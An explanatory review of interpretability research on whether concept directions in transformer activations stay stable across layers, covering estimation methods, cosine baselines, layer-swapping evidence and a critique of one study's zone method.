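# Whether Concept Directions Persist Across the Layers of Transformer Models

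## Concept directions, layers and diffusion transformers

A transformer is a neural network that represents each piece of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises those vectors in a series of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and so are many systems that generate images and audio. The vectors inside a trained model are called its activations. Researchers often find that a concept such as positive sentiment or refusal corresponds to a direction, meaning that activations for inputs that contain the concept lie further along it than activations for inputs that do not. They can then use the direction to detect the concept in the activations, or add the direction to the activations to change what the model produces.

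*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) points out that the usual methods for finding a concept direction give a single vector at a single layer. A transformer has dozens of layers. If a refusal direction found at layer 15 still marks refusal at layer 20, one estimate can be used for much of the network. Otherwise, a monitor or steering method that relies on that estimate can fail without any visible error.

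### Transformer layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a learned table. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which might be entry 1777 in the vocabulary, the number used to look up its vector. The vector has the same number of values at every layer, 4,096 in many models with seven or eight billion parameters.

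Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the layer as a whole does this:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is a token's vector as it enters layer l, and f is everything the layer computes, including what attention draws from other tokens, which the notation leaves out. The vector h is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

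*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it by a linear projection and writes to it by addition, and what it writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it by adding the negative. The paper reports hints of such deletion in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. An attention layer consists of parallel units called heads, each working in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so layers can use different parts of the stream without interfering with one another. This account was worked out on models with at most two layers and no perceptrons. It explains what the architecture allows, but measurements are needed to find out how large models use the stream.

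The additive equation also shows how a concept's direction can change. Let δ(l) be the mean activation of inputs with the concept minus the mean of inputs without it. Averaging the equation over each group and subtracting gives

δ(l+1) = δ(l) + (mean of f with the concept − mean of f without it).

Each layer adds its own contribution to the full difference from the previous layer. A contribution that is small, or parallel to the existing difference, barely changes the direction. A large contribution in another direction rotates it, and one in the opposite direction can cancel the difference. The same architecture allows all of these outcomes.

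Comparing directions between layers makes sense only if the layers share coordinates, as they do in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, together with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the same rotation must apply at every layer, so angles between directions at different depths stay the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider the queries and keys inside an attention head, whose products determine how much one token draws on another. Stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to match leaves the model's function unchanged but alters angles among the queries, so an angle measured there depends partly on how the model happens to store its weights.

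### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term. In its version, each feature of the input has its own direction W, and an activation with several features present is a weighted sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each x is the strength of one feature. The activation vector is linear in the feature strengths, though the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are nearly perpendicular, but one active feature then looks like faint traces of others. The paper demonstrated this arrangement, called superposition, in small networks on synthetic data.

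*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can say that any counterexample is a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis separately for each combination of model, location in the model, feature and dataset.

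The way researchers define a feature can strongly affect how accurately a linear classifier detects it. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers fitted linear classifiers to the activations of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Classifiers that distinguished black discs from white ones reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers redefined the feature as "my disc" against "your disc", accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99 per cent.

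The mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, just before the model scores the next token, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. One study of six concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, found that reading and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Even if a concept is represented linearly at two layers of the same model, its directions at those layers may differ.

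### Estimating a direction

Most methods start from contrasting examples, such as a question followed by an answer that displays some behaviour and the same question followed by one that does not. The experimenter runs both through the model and records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at a chosen layer. The difference of means is then

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

over N pairs. It is the most common way to build a steering vector in language models, according to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a paper that carries the technique over to a generator of particle-physics data.

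*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a formal justification for using the difference of means. When the same vector v is added to the activation h⁻ of every negative example, the difference of means brings h⁻ + v closest to the paired positive activation h⁺ in mean squared distance. This guarantee covers only the average, and individual pairs can differ from one another in large ways that cancel in the mean. Moving activations closer to h⁺ also does not guarantee the desired change in the output.

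A linear probe is a classifier that predicts that the concept is present when w·h + b is positive. Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and w serves as the direction. The third estimator, the first principal component, is the direction along which the activations (or the differences h⁺ − h⁻) vary most. This variation may be unrelated to the concept. Im and Li consider pairs that all differ by the same vector. The difference of means recovers that vector exactly, but the differences have no variance, so their first principal component does not exist.

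In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe to distinguish moral from immoral behaviour at each layer of several models. They found that most principal components of the activations aligned with the probe little or not at all. Im and Li compared ways of estimating a concept direction by steering a Llama chat model at layer 13 towards seven behaviours and scoring it on multiple-choice questions. The difference of means had the highest accuracy on all seven. For refusal, it reached 90 per cent, compared with 80 for the classifier direction and 64 for the principal component of the differences.

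The difference of means and the probe often give similar directions, but not always. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them at each layer using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions. For compassion, the average similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model. A similarity of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the two methods' directions at the same layer. A study that used a probe at one layer and a difference of means at another could therefore report a rotation between layers that was caused by the change of method.

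Yao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a mathematical difference between the two vectors. A difference of means is a displacement between activations, whereas probe weights are a rule for measuring activations. Doubling the scale of one coordinate doubles the displacement along it, but the probe's weight on that coordinate must halve to give the same reading. The angle between the two vectors therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

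### Reading, steering and ablation

Once an experimenter has a direction, there are three common uses for it. Write v̂ for v scaled to length 1.

- Reading computes v̂·h, the position of an activation along the direction.
- Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers run on the altered activation.
- Ablation replaces h with h − (v̂·h)v̂, which removes the component along the direction and leaves the rest alone.

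The last two need at least a control with random directions, since any sufficiently large disturbance will change a model somehow. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ran this control for ablation on 472 pairings of a concept with a language model. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation between inputs with and without the concept by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for a random direction. The gap shows that the direction is specific to the concept. But separation here is the distance between the two groups' mean activations, scaled by their spread, so a difference-of-means direction is almost bound to account for much of it. The result also doesn't show whether removing the direction would change the model's text.

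### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The standard comparison of two directions u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Some studies drop the sign, Henry's among them, and then a complete reversal counts as no change.

In high dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. If u points along the first coordinate axis, its cosine with a random unit vector v is v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the typical (root-mean-square) cosine is 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

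A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times the typical chance value. It also corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, with only 9 per cent of one unit vector's squared length lying along the other. Two directions with this cosine are therefore far more alike than chance would predict but still mostly different, and disagreements over whether a direction persists can come from emphasising one of these facts over the other.

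The baseline also helps prevent reading too much into near-zero cosines. Some early work took such cosines between unrelated concepts as evidence of special structure. Lee and colleagues report that this claim weakened after others observed that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too.

The figure of 1/64 also assumes that vectors are spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, but activations are not. Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that token embeddings mainly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions. Two unrelated concept directions may therefore overlap more than random vectors would, so running the same estimator on shuffled labels gives a stricter baseline.

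### Four meanings of "persist"

The claim that a concept direction persists across layers can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

1. The concept is readable at every layer. The experimenter trains a new probe at each depth and checks its accuracy.
2. The estimated directions are similar. The experimenter estimates a direction at each depth, always by the same method, and computes the cosines (allowing for the error that comes from a finite sample).
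3. One probe transfers. The experimenter trains a probe at one layer, freezes it and measures its accuracy at others.
4. One vector has the same causal effect. The experimenter adds or ablates the same vector at several layers and compares the outputs.

The first can hold while the others fail, as a residual stream with only two numbers shows. Suppose the stream at layer 1 is (a, b), where a is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and b is unrelated. The layer adds (−a−b, a−b), so the stream at layer 2 is (−b, a), the old vector after a quarter turn. The model's output depends only on the second number at layer 2.

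A new probe trained at either layer reads the concept perfectly, using the first number at layer 1 and the second at layer 2. The two directions are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, but a simple rule, the quarter turn, converts one exactly into the other. The layer-1 probe performs at chance when moved to layer 2, because there it reads −b. Adding 1 to the first number at layer 1 changes the output, because the quarter turn carries the addition over to the second number. The same addition at layer 2 does not change the output.

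A probe can also transfer between layers whose concept directions differ. Suppose δ, the difference of means, has length 1 at layer 10, and each of the next three layers adds a contribution of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. By layer 13, δ has length 2 and its cosine with the layer-10 direction has fallen to 0.5. The means of the two groups are still 1 apart along the layer-10 direction, so the old probe keeps working unless the spread along that direction has grown.

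Low cosines also do not rule out similar effects. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, using 36 datasets and a Llama 2 chat model. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun compared prompt types rather than layers, but the result is a reason not to infer a difference in function from a difference in angle.

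The reverse inference is also unreliable. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, which is why Lee and colleagues treat the formation of a representation and its use as separate claims. A vector added at layer 10 also passes through more of the network than the same vector added at layer 25, so its effects may differ even if the concept has the same direction at both layers.

### Diffusion transformers

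To make a picture, a diffusion model starts with random noise and runs the same network repeatedly, perhaps 20 times, removing some of the noise each time. The input at each step is a mixture of picture and noise, from nearly all noise at the start to almost none at the end. In a diffusion transformer (DiT), the network is a stack of transformer layers, and each token represents a small patch of the image, usually in compressed form.

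The residual stream works as before, except that the layer has more to go on:

h(l+1, t) = h(l, t) + f(h(l, t), c, t)

where t is the step number and c is the text prompt. The step number typically enters as a set of scales and shifts that adjust the activations in every layer, so the same weights can act differently early and late in the process. The prompt enters in one of two main ways. In some models the image tokens draw on a fixed set of prompt vectors through an extra attention operation. Others keep a text stream and an image stream, two sets of token vectors with separate weights, which exchange information through joint attention and both change from layer to layer.

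In a diffusion transformer, a concept direction belongs to a layer and a denoising step. With 28 layers and 20 steps, there are 560 places to estimate one, and experimenters usually have to average over image patches to get a single vector at each. Directions at different steps share coordinates because every step uses the same weights. Text and image streams with separate weights don't share coordinates in this way, since neither adds its vectors directly to the other, so a direction from one has no automatic counterpart in the other. Steering is also harder to interpret than in a single pass through a language model because a change at an early step alters the image that every later step receives.

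### Three views

Most of the evidence on whether concept directions persist across layers comes from language models, and researchers interpret it in three ways. Some hold that one direction works across many layers, because earlier layers write features into parts of the residual stream that later layers read. *Talking Heads* documents this mechanism in two models. Others, including Henry, hold that the direction rotates with depth, so an estimate from one layer can be a poor guide to the direction at the next. A third view is that the concept persists while its direction changes, and that a definite map turns the direction at one layer into its counterpart at another. Yao and colleagues argue that anyone who moves a direction between reading points needs to state that map.

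## The case that one direction serves many layers

The argument that one direction can serve many layers starts from the additive equation for the difference of means. Write u(l) for what layer l contributes to that difference, so that δ(l+1) = δ(l) + u(l). Between layer m and a later layer n, the contributions add up:

δ(n) = δ(m) + u(m) + u(m+1) + … + u(n−1).

The earlier difference δ(m) therefore survives in the sum unless later terms cancel it.

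### What addition preserves

Suppose the difference of means has length 10 at one layer, and each later layer adds a difference of length 5 that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. By Pythagoras, the total difference after n more layers has length √(100 + 25n), and its cosine with the starting direction is 10/√(100 + 25n).

| Layers after the start | Length of δ | Cosine with the starting direction | Cosine with the previous layer | Projection on the starting direction |
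|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 10 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 10 |
| 24 | 26.5 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 10 |

After 24 layers, the difference of means points about 68 degrees away from where it started, and the starting direction accounts for only a seventh of its squared length. Judged by cosine, the direction seems to have mostly changed, but the two groups of inputs are still 10 apart when projected onto the starting direction, exactly as far as at the beginning.

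Cosines between adjacent layers rise with depth because the total grows while the additions stay the same size. Cosines between layers further apart rise too, from 0.53 between the starting layer and the tenth layer after it to 0.76 between the tenth and the twentieth. Directions can therefore seem to stabilize in the later layers even though every layer adds as much new material as the one before.

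All this depends on the writes being perpendicular. Two layers writing 5 units each against the starting direction would erase the difference completely.

### How large the updates are in practice

In most current language models, each part of a layer first rescales its input to a standard size, a step called normalization. As Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, this gives every layer's update the same expected size when training begins. Training could enlarge the weights of later layers so that their updates keep pace with the growing stream, but most training runs discourage this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This gives some reason to expect later layers to change the stream's direction less.

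Csordás and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school-level maths problems. The residual stream grew rapidly with depth, while the updates to it grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the updates stayed about the same size through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and grew again only in the last few layers.

However, the average cosine between the updates and the stream changed with depth. It was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive in the layers just after, and negative for most of the rest of the first half, then turned positive around the middle. The paper interprets negative values as erasing features and positive ones as strengthening them. On that interpretation, a direction written early is most likely to be erased before the midpoint.

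But these cosines describe the whole activation. Part of an activation is common to all inputs and cancels in a difference of means, so a layer can shrink that part without affecting the concept. Testing whether layers erase a particular concept would require measuring the cosine between u(l) and δ(l).

Some components look suited to erasing information. Besides the neurons already mentioned, Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of part of what they read. They caution that such heads may delete it only under certain conditions.

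Normalization also limits the argument, because a direction can survive in the stream while later layers respond to it less. Normalization rescales every component by the same factor, so if the stream doubles in length between two layers, a component whose length stays the same enters the later layer's computation at half its former strength. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) shows that this common factor lets otherwise separate subspaces interfere, unless the model learns a strict arrangement of them. In models trained to do addition, disturbing the lengths by up to about 10 per cent made attention jump to a different token in 1 per cent of cases.

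### Why later layers might read the same direction

A surviving component has no effect unless a later layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues describe this connection using "virtual weights". If an early layer writes through a matrix W_out and a later one reads through W_in, the product W_in·W_out gives the strength of the direct connection between them, regardless of the layers in between (normalization aside). Several later layers can use the same written direction if their reading matrices all respond to it. *Talking Heads* traced such connections in a mechanism that suppresses selected items in a context. One of the subspaces it identified in GPT-2 has three dimensions, so even a well-documented channel between layers can span more than one direction.

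Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that fixed directions follow from the architecture itself. Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem makes four assumptions about the model:

- Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
- The interfaces that pass information on are linear. These are the unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into token scores, and the matrices that determine what an attention head copies between tokens.
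- The model uses the same weights at every token position.
- The scores for the next token are a linear function of the last activation.

The theorem also restricts which features it covers. A feature must occur in more than one context, and a single linear rule must recover its value in all of them. If h(c) is the activation in context c, W is the interface matrix and f(c) is the feature's value, there must be a fixed vector φ such that

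φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c))

for some function g. Setting w = Wᵀφ turns the left-hand side into w·h(c), the reading of the activation along w.

In the proof, two contexts that require the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Each activation therefore splits into a relevant part, which carries the reading, and a remainder perpendicular to w. The relevant parts from all contexts span a subspace, which does not depend on any one context because w is fixed. The paper argues that this subspace is a single line for a feature with two values.

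The second step has a gap. The paper calls the split unique, but any vector with the right reading could serve as the relevant part, including the entire activation. The split is unique if the relevant part must lie along w, but the subspace is then just the line through w. This makes the conclusion close to the assumption, since a fixed linear rule reads along a fixed direction. The theorem is still useful for stating the condition under which a direction must hold across contexts.

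Like the weights of a probe, the vector w also gives a reading of each activation, which is the dot product of the two. The difference of means between two groups can change while the gap between their average readings stays the same. Suppose w is (1, 0, 0), and the difference of means is (1, 3, 0) in one setting and (1, 0, 3) in another. The average readings differ by 1 in both settings, but the cosine between the two differences of means is only 0.1.

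### How far the theorem reaches across layers

The theorem proves invariance across contexts for one linear readout. The unembedding matrix reads only the last layer, and each attention layer has its own matrices. If the heads at layers 10 and 20 read a concept along different vectors w, the theorem holds separately at each layer but does not limit the angle between those vectors. It extends from one layer to another only if both use the same readout.

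The final activation h is the activation at any earlier layer plus all later updates, so the unembedding's reading w·h is the sum of each term's dot product with w. Anything an early layer writes along w therefore reaches the output directly unless a later layer cancels it. This favors many layers writing along the directions that the unembedding reads, but doesn't require it, because an early layer can write a concept in another direction and a later layer can convert it.

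Saurez and colleagues tested the role of the readout by training a two-layer transformer on a small task, division modulo 97. They replaced its linear unembedding with a multilayer perceptron, which can read non-linear patterns, and trained a linear probe on the same activations without letting the probe influence the model. The perceptron reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, compared with about 20 per cent for the probe. Sometimes the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded too.

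The experiment shows that a network with a non-linear readout can form representations that a linear probe decodes poorly. This supports the link between readout and geometry at the end of a network. The experiment did not compare directions at different depths, and the circle spans two dimensions.

The paper also predicts that if "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" express the same feature, the activation for the word should point the same way as the average activation for such descriptions. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers counted the attention heads in which a class word was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. A caption gives the share of such heads as 91.5 per cent for countries, 97.6 for animals, 86.0 for cartoon characters and 89.6 for emotions, but the main text gives an inconsistent range of 89.6 to 98.6 per cent.

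Both sets of figures show wide agreement between words and descriptions. However, each comparison was within a single head, so the percentages could be high even if every layer used a different direction for "France". The count also records only which similarity was greater, not whether either was high. The paper adds that features that work by affecting which token the model attends to may not be invariant, and that the theory doesn't specify when a subspace narrows to a single direction.

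### The logit lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, directly tests whether layers share a readout. It applies the unembedding matrix, which has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, to the activations of an earlier layer as if that layer were the last. It therefore uses tens of thousands of directions fitted to the last layer, unchanged, at all the others. If each layer encoded the next token in its own way, the results would be nonsense.

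In GPT-2, the intermediate guesses often make sense well before the final layer. For example, given the words "model with 175" from a description of GPT-3, one intermediate guess is "million", while the actual next word is "billion". Guesses from the earliest layers are sometimes nonsense.

Later measurements suggest that the lens works mainly in the second half of a network. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that the lens's predictions moved little towards the model's final ones in the early and middle layers. Csordás and colleagues compared the lens's top five tokens with the model's final top five in Llama 3.1 70B, and found that the overlap rose sharply around the middle. The updates shrink at about the same depth.

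*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for two other language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Both have an additive residual stream, so addition alone does not ensure that a readout from the last layer will work at earlier layers. The paper also warns that the representation of features may change between layers even where the lens appears to work.

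In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a model's weights. They used the embedding matrix to translate the weights of every layer into lists of words, working mainly with a medium-sized GPT-2. After they trained the model further on film reviews, the changes in its weights translated into words about sentiment towards films. They conclude that one linear space can describe the parameters of all layers. The method ignores normalization and in principle requires a linear unembedding, which GPT-2 has but some other transformers lack.

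These results concern directions for individual words in the vocabulary. A concept such as honesty affects many possible next words and has no single row in the unembedding matrix, so its direction could change from layer to layer even if the word directions remain readable.

### Skipping and swapping layers

Other researchers tested for a common format by changing which layer receives which input. In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun, Pickett and colleagues skipped or rearranged the layers of trained models, without retraining Llama 2, their main model. In its 32-layer version, passing layer 4's output straight to layer 6 or swapping two neighbouring layers did little damage, except among the first and last few layers. Running the whole middle section in random or reversed order hurt performance gradually, and less than skipping it did.

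"Transformer Layers as Painters" compared activations across the layers of the 40-layer Llama 2. The middle layers formed one group with high cosine similarity, separate from the first four layers and the last one or two. The paper concluded that the middle layers share a representation space. They still do different work, because replacing them all with copies of the central layer did more damage than any other change in the study.

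Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, though changes to the first layer severely reduced it. The researchers proposed that models work in four overlapping stages: combining tokens into words and names, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening those predictions. If models shift from building features to making predictions around the middle layers, a direction may serve many layers within a stage without serving the whole network.

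Tolerance for a missing layer is only limited evidence that concepts keep the same direction across layers. If a layer adds little, skipping it barely changes what the next layer receives, whatever directions the two layers use. High similarity between activations at different layers is also limited evidence. Suppose every activation contains a common vector of length 50, and a concept adds a vector of length 5 in one direction at layer 10 and in a perpendicular direction at layer 20. When the concept is present, the activations at the two layers are (50, 5, 0) and (50, 0, 5). Their cosine is 0.99, even though the cosine between the concept directions is 0.

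Work since 2024 has confirmed the broad pattern and found more variation between models. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) describes a method that chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each input. The chosen paths almost always kept the earliest layers. Smaller models mainly skipped layers in a narrow middle region, while larger models skipped layers across a wider range.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice in a row improved accuracy on part of a general-knowledge test. On the second pass, layer 18 receives layer 22's output, so the improvement is hard to explain unless that output has a similar format to layer 18's usual input. Mixing layers from before and after layer 6 made accuracy collapse.

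Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, copied one layer's weights over another's and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the divergence was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged 1.13 over most neighbouring pairs.

Garcia also compared two ways of choosing a layer to remove from Qwen3-8B. The first, based on similarity of activations, selected layer 7, and removing it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6 per cent. The second, based on how little the predictions changed when two layers were swapped, selected layer 17, whose removal raised perplexity by 2.5 per cent. Layers with similar activations can therefore differ in how much the model depends on them.

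Skipping consecutive layers does more harm than skipping separate ones. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by diffusion. The model kept 94 per cent of its score on maths problems when the method avoided skipping consecutive layers, and 40 per cent when the method was allowed to skip them. The difference could arise because layers further apart use more different formats, or because the model loses a whole block of computation.

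### Similar directions at nearby layers

Comparing concept directions at different layers avoids the problem of the common vector. Heat maps from 2023 show the cosine between directions for the same behaviour at every pair of layers in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Each direction is the difference between two mean activations at the answer token of multiple-choice questions. For myopia, a preference for short-term gains, directions from nearby layers agree in the last two thirds of the base model but not in the first third. The pattern is similar for self-awareness in the chat version.

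One explanation is that the model has computed the abstract concept by about layer 11 and represents it more consistently from there on. The heat maps alone cannot confirm this, because the worked example also produces a band of agreement that widens with depth, even though it has no layer at which the concept is completed. Comparing the lengths of u(l) and δ(l) at each layer would help distinguish the two cases. In a two-dimensional projection, the directions after about layer 8 trace an inverted U that peaks around layer 11 or 12, so they keep moving in the later layers, but in smaller steps.

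More recent models show the same local agreement. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For one direction at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B, the researchers found close matches in adjacent layers and weaker ones further away. Adding the layer-28 direction at earlier layers also had a comparably strong effect.

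Some directions are similar even in distant layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared steering vectors for four kinds of cue, each taken from the layer selected for that cue. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. The fourth did not align with the others. In a separate comparison across datasets, a vector from layer 3 matched none of the rest, which fits the evidence that the earliest layers use a different format.

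Other studies find much lower agreement over similar distances. Henry reports a mean cosine of 0.285 between the start and end of the region where a concept takes shape. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers for the one direction that came close to persisting. In the worked example, the cosine is 0.4 after 21 layers even though the original difference is fully intact. A cosine of that size therefore cannot show whether later layers erased the old direction or only added to it, but the projection onto the old direction can.

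## The case that the direction rotates with depth

Henry made the broadest measurements of rotation, tracking 17 concepts through 29 language models. The main result is the average cosine of 0.285 mentioned above. It measures the similarity between a concept's directions at the start and end of a stretch of the network that Henry calls a Concept Allocation Zone, so its meaning depends on how the method picks those two layers.

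### How Henry divides a network into zones

Each concept has 250 pairs of passages, except one, which has 249. One passage in a pair expresses the concept, and the other covers the same topic without expressing it. Fourteen language models wrote the passages, and Henry kept a pair only if all the models that contributed to it agreed on the labels. The concepts range from negation and plurality to deception, urgency and threat severity. Henry ran every passage through each of the 29 models and recorded the residual stream at the passage's last token after every layer.

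Human raters later checked a sample of the pairs. They found that most were sound for 14 concepts, but for moral valence, causation and deception, many of the "without" passages expressed the opposite of the concept. A direction estimated from such pairs might run from morally bad to morally good, rather than from neutral to moral. Its rotation can still be measured, but the concept's name describes the direction less accurately.

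The method then scores how far apart the two groups of activations are at each layer l:

S(l) = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(V⁺ + V⁻))

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean activations with and without the concept, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the variances of the two groups, each summed over all dimensions. Dividing by the groups' spread accounts for the growth of the residual stream with depth. *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry's companion paper, warns that the score only roughly indicates how well a linear classifier would do. A few dimensions with very large variance can dominate the denominator even if a classifier could ignore them.

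The score often has several peaks when plotted against depth. The software places a boundary at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks, and each stretch between boundaries is a zone. It ignores peaks that stand out by less than 0.5 per cent of the curve's maximum and merges two zones if the valley between them is shallower than 3 per cent. In Pythia 1.4B, for example, the curve for temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12, which gives two zones.

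The zones together cover every layer of the network, so being in a zone does not make a layer special. The first zone starts at the first layer and the last ends at the final layer, whatever the shape of the curve there. For causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone spans all 48 layers. The method also ranks zones by a salience score but does not use it to exclude any. The score is based on the height of the zone's peak, the peak's width and how concentrated the activations are along one direction.

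A Geometric Evolution Map is the record of a concept's direction across one zone. At each layer, Henry takes the difference of means and scales it to length 1, giving u(l). The entry-exit cosine is then

|u(start) · u(end)|,

where start and end are the zone's first and last layers. Henry calls u(end) the settled direction. Nothing in the calculation links one layer's estimate to the next, so "rotation" here means that separate estimates disagree.

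### How much the direction changes

Seventeen concepts in 29 models give 493 pairings, with an average of 2.21 zones each. Henry averaged the entry-exit cosine over the zones in each pairing, and the mean across pairings was 0.285. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of pairings and below 0.1 in 15.4 per cent, where the two directions were almost perpendicular. The largest turn between neighbouring layers averaged 0.38, measured as 1 minus the cosine, which corresponds to about 52 degrees.

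All 29 models had a mean below 0.5, but they varied widely:

| Model | Layers | Mean entry-exit cosine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.103 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.205 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 0.326 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 0.489 |

The amount of rotation does not simply follow model size. Formality and credibility were the concepts that rotated least. Concepts that rotated more tended to have their main zone end deeper in the network. Part of that link comes from the width of the zones, and the link was no longer statistically significant across the 29 models after Henry controlled for width.

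These cosines are far above the chance level, which is between 0.014 and 0.044 for models of these widths, so some of the old direction remains in the new one. The direction may have rotated because the layers added to it, as in the additive example, rather than because they erased part of it. Henry does not report the projections onto the entry direction, which would help distinguish the two.

Stable relations between concepts are also compatible with rotation. *The Concept Allocation Zone* cites a study of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that their geometry was stable over much of the model's depth. If all the emotion directions rotated together, the angles between them would stay the same even as each direction changed.

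### What the choice of layers does to the result

Wider zones leave more room for change. Henry found a correlation of −0.53 between a zone's entry-exit cosine and the number of layers it spans. Different software settings could therefore raise or lower the average cosine without any change to the models. The largest single-layer turn is less affected by this problem, since its correlation with width is only −0.07. The zone boundaries are also uncertain. When Henry divided the passage pairs in half and located the boundary from each half, the two layers matched in only 55.2 per cent of the cases tested.

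Henry's average also includes many comparisons that involve the first or last layer of the network. The 493 pairings contain 1,091 zones, and each pairing has exactly one zone that starts at the first layer and one that ends at the last, so 45 per cent of the entry-exit comparisons start at the first layer and the same share end at the last. In 113 pairings, a single zone spans the whole network, so the comparison is between the network's first and last layers. Layer-swapping experiments already suggested that the first and last few layers use different formats from the middle. The average therefore combines any such difference with any rotation among the middle layers, where most steering methods intervene.

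Henry drops the sign of each cosine, arguing that the sign depends only on which group is labeled positive. But the labels are the same at every layer, so a reversal between layers would be a real change, and a steering vector taken before it would point the wrong way after it. Dropping the sign hides any such reversal and can only make the directions look more persistent than they are, since the signed average cannot be higher than 0.285.

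### Whether the direction settles

Henry proposes that a concept's direction rotates while the model assembles the concept, and that the direction then settles. The test compares the settled direction at the end of a zone with the direction one layer later. The cosine between them averaged 0.906 over all 1,091 zones, but 493 of these zones end at the model's last layer. For those zones, the test compared the last layer's direction with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. The other 598 zones averaged 0.828, and about half of them exceeded 0.85.

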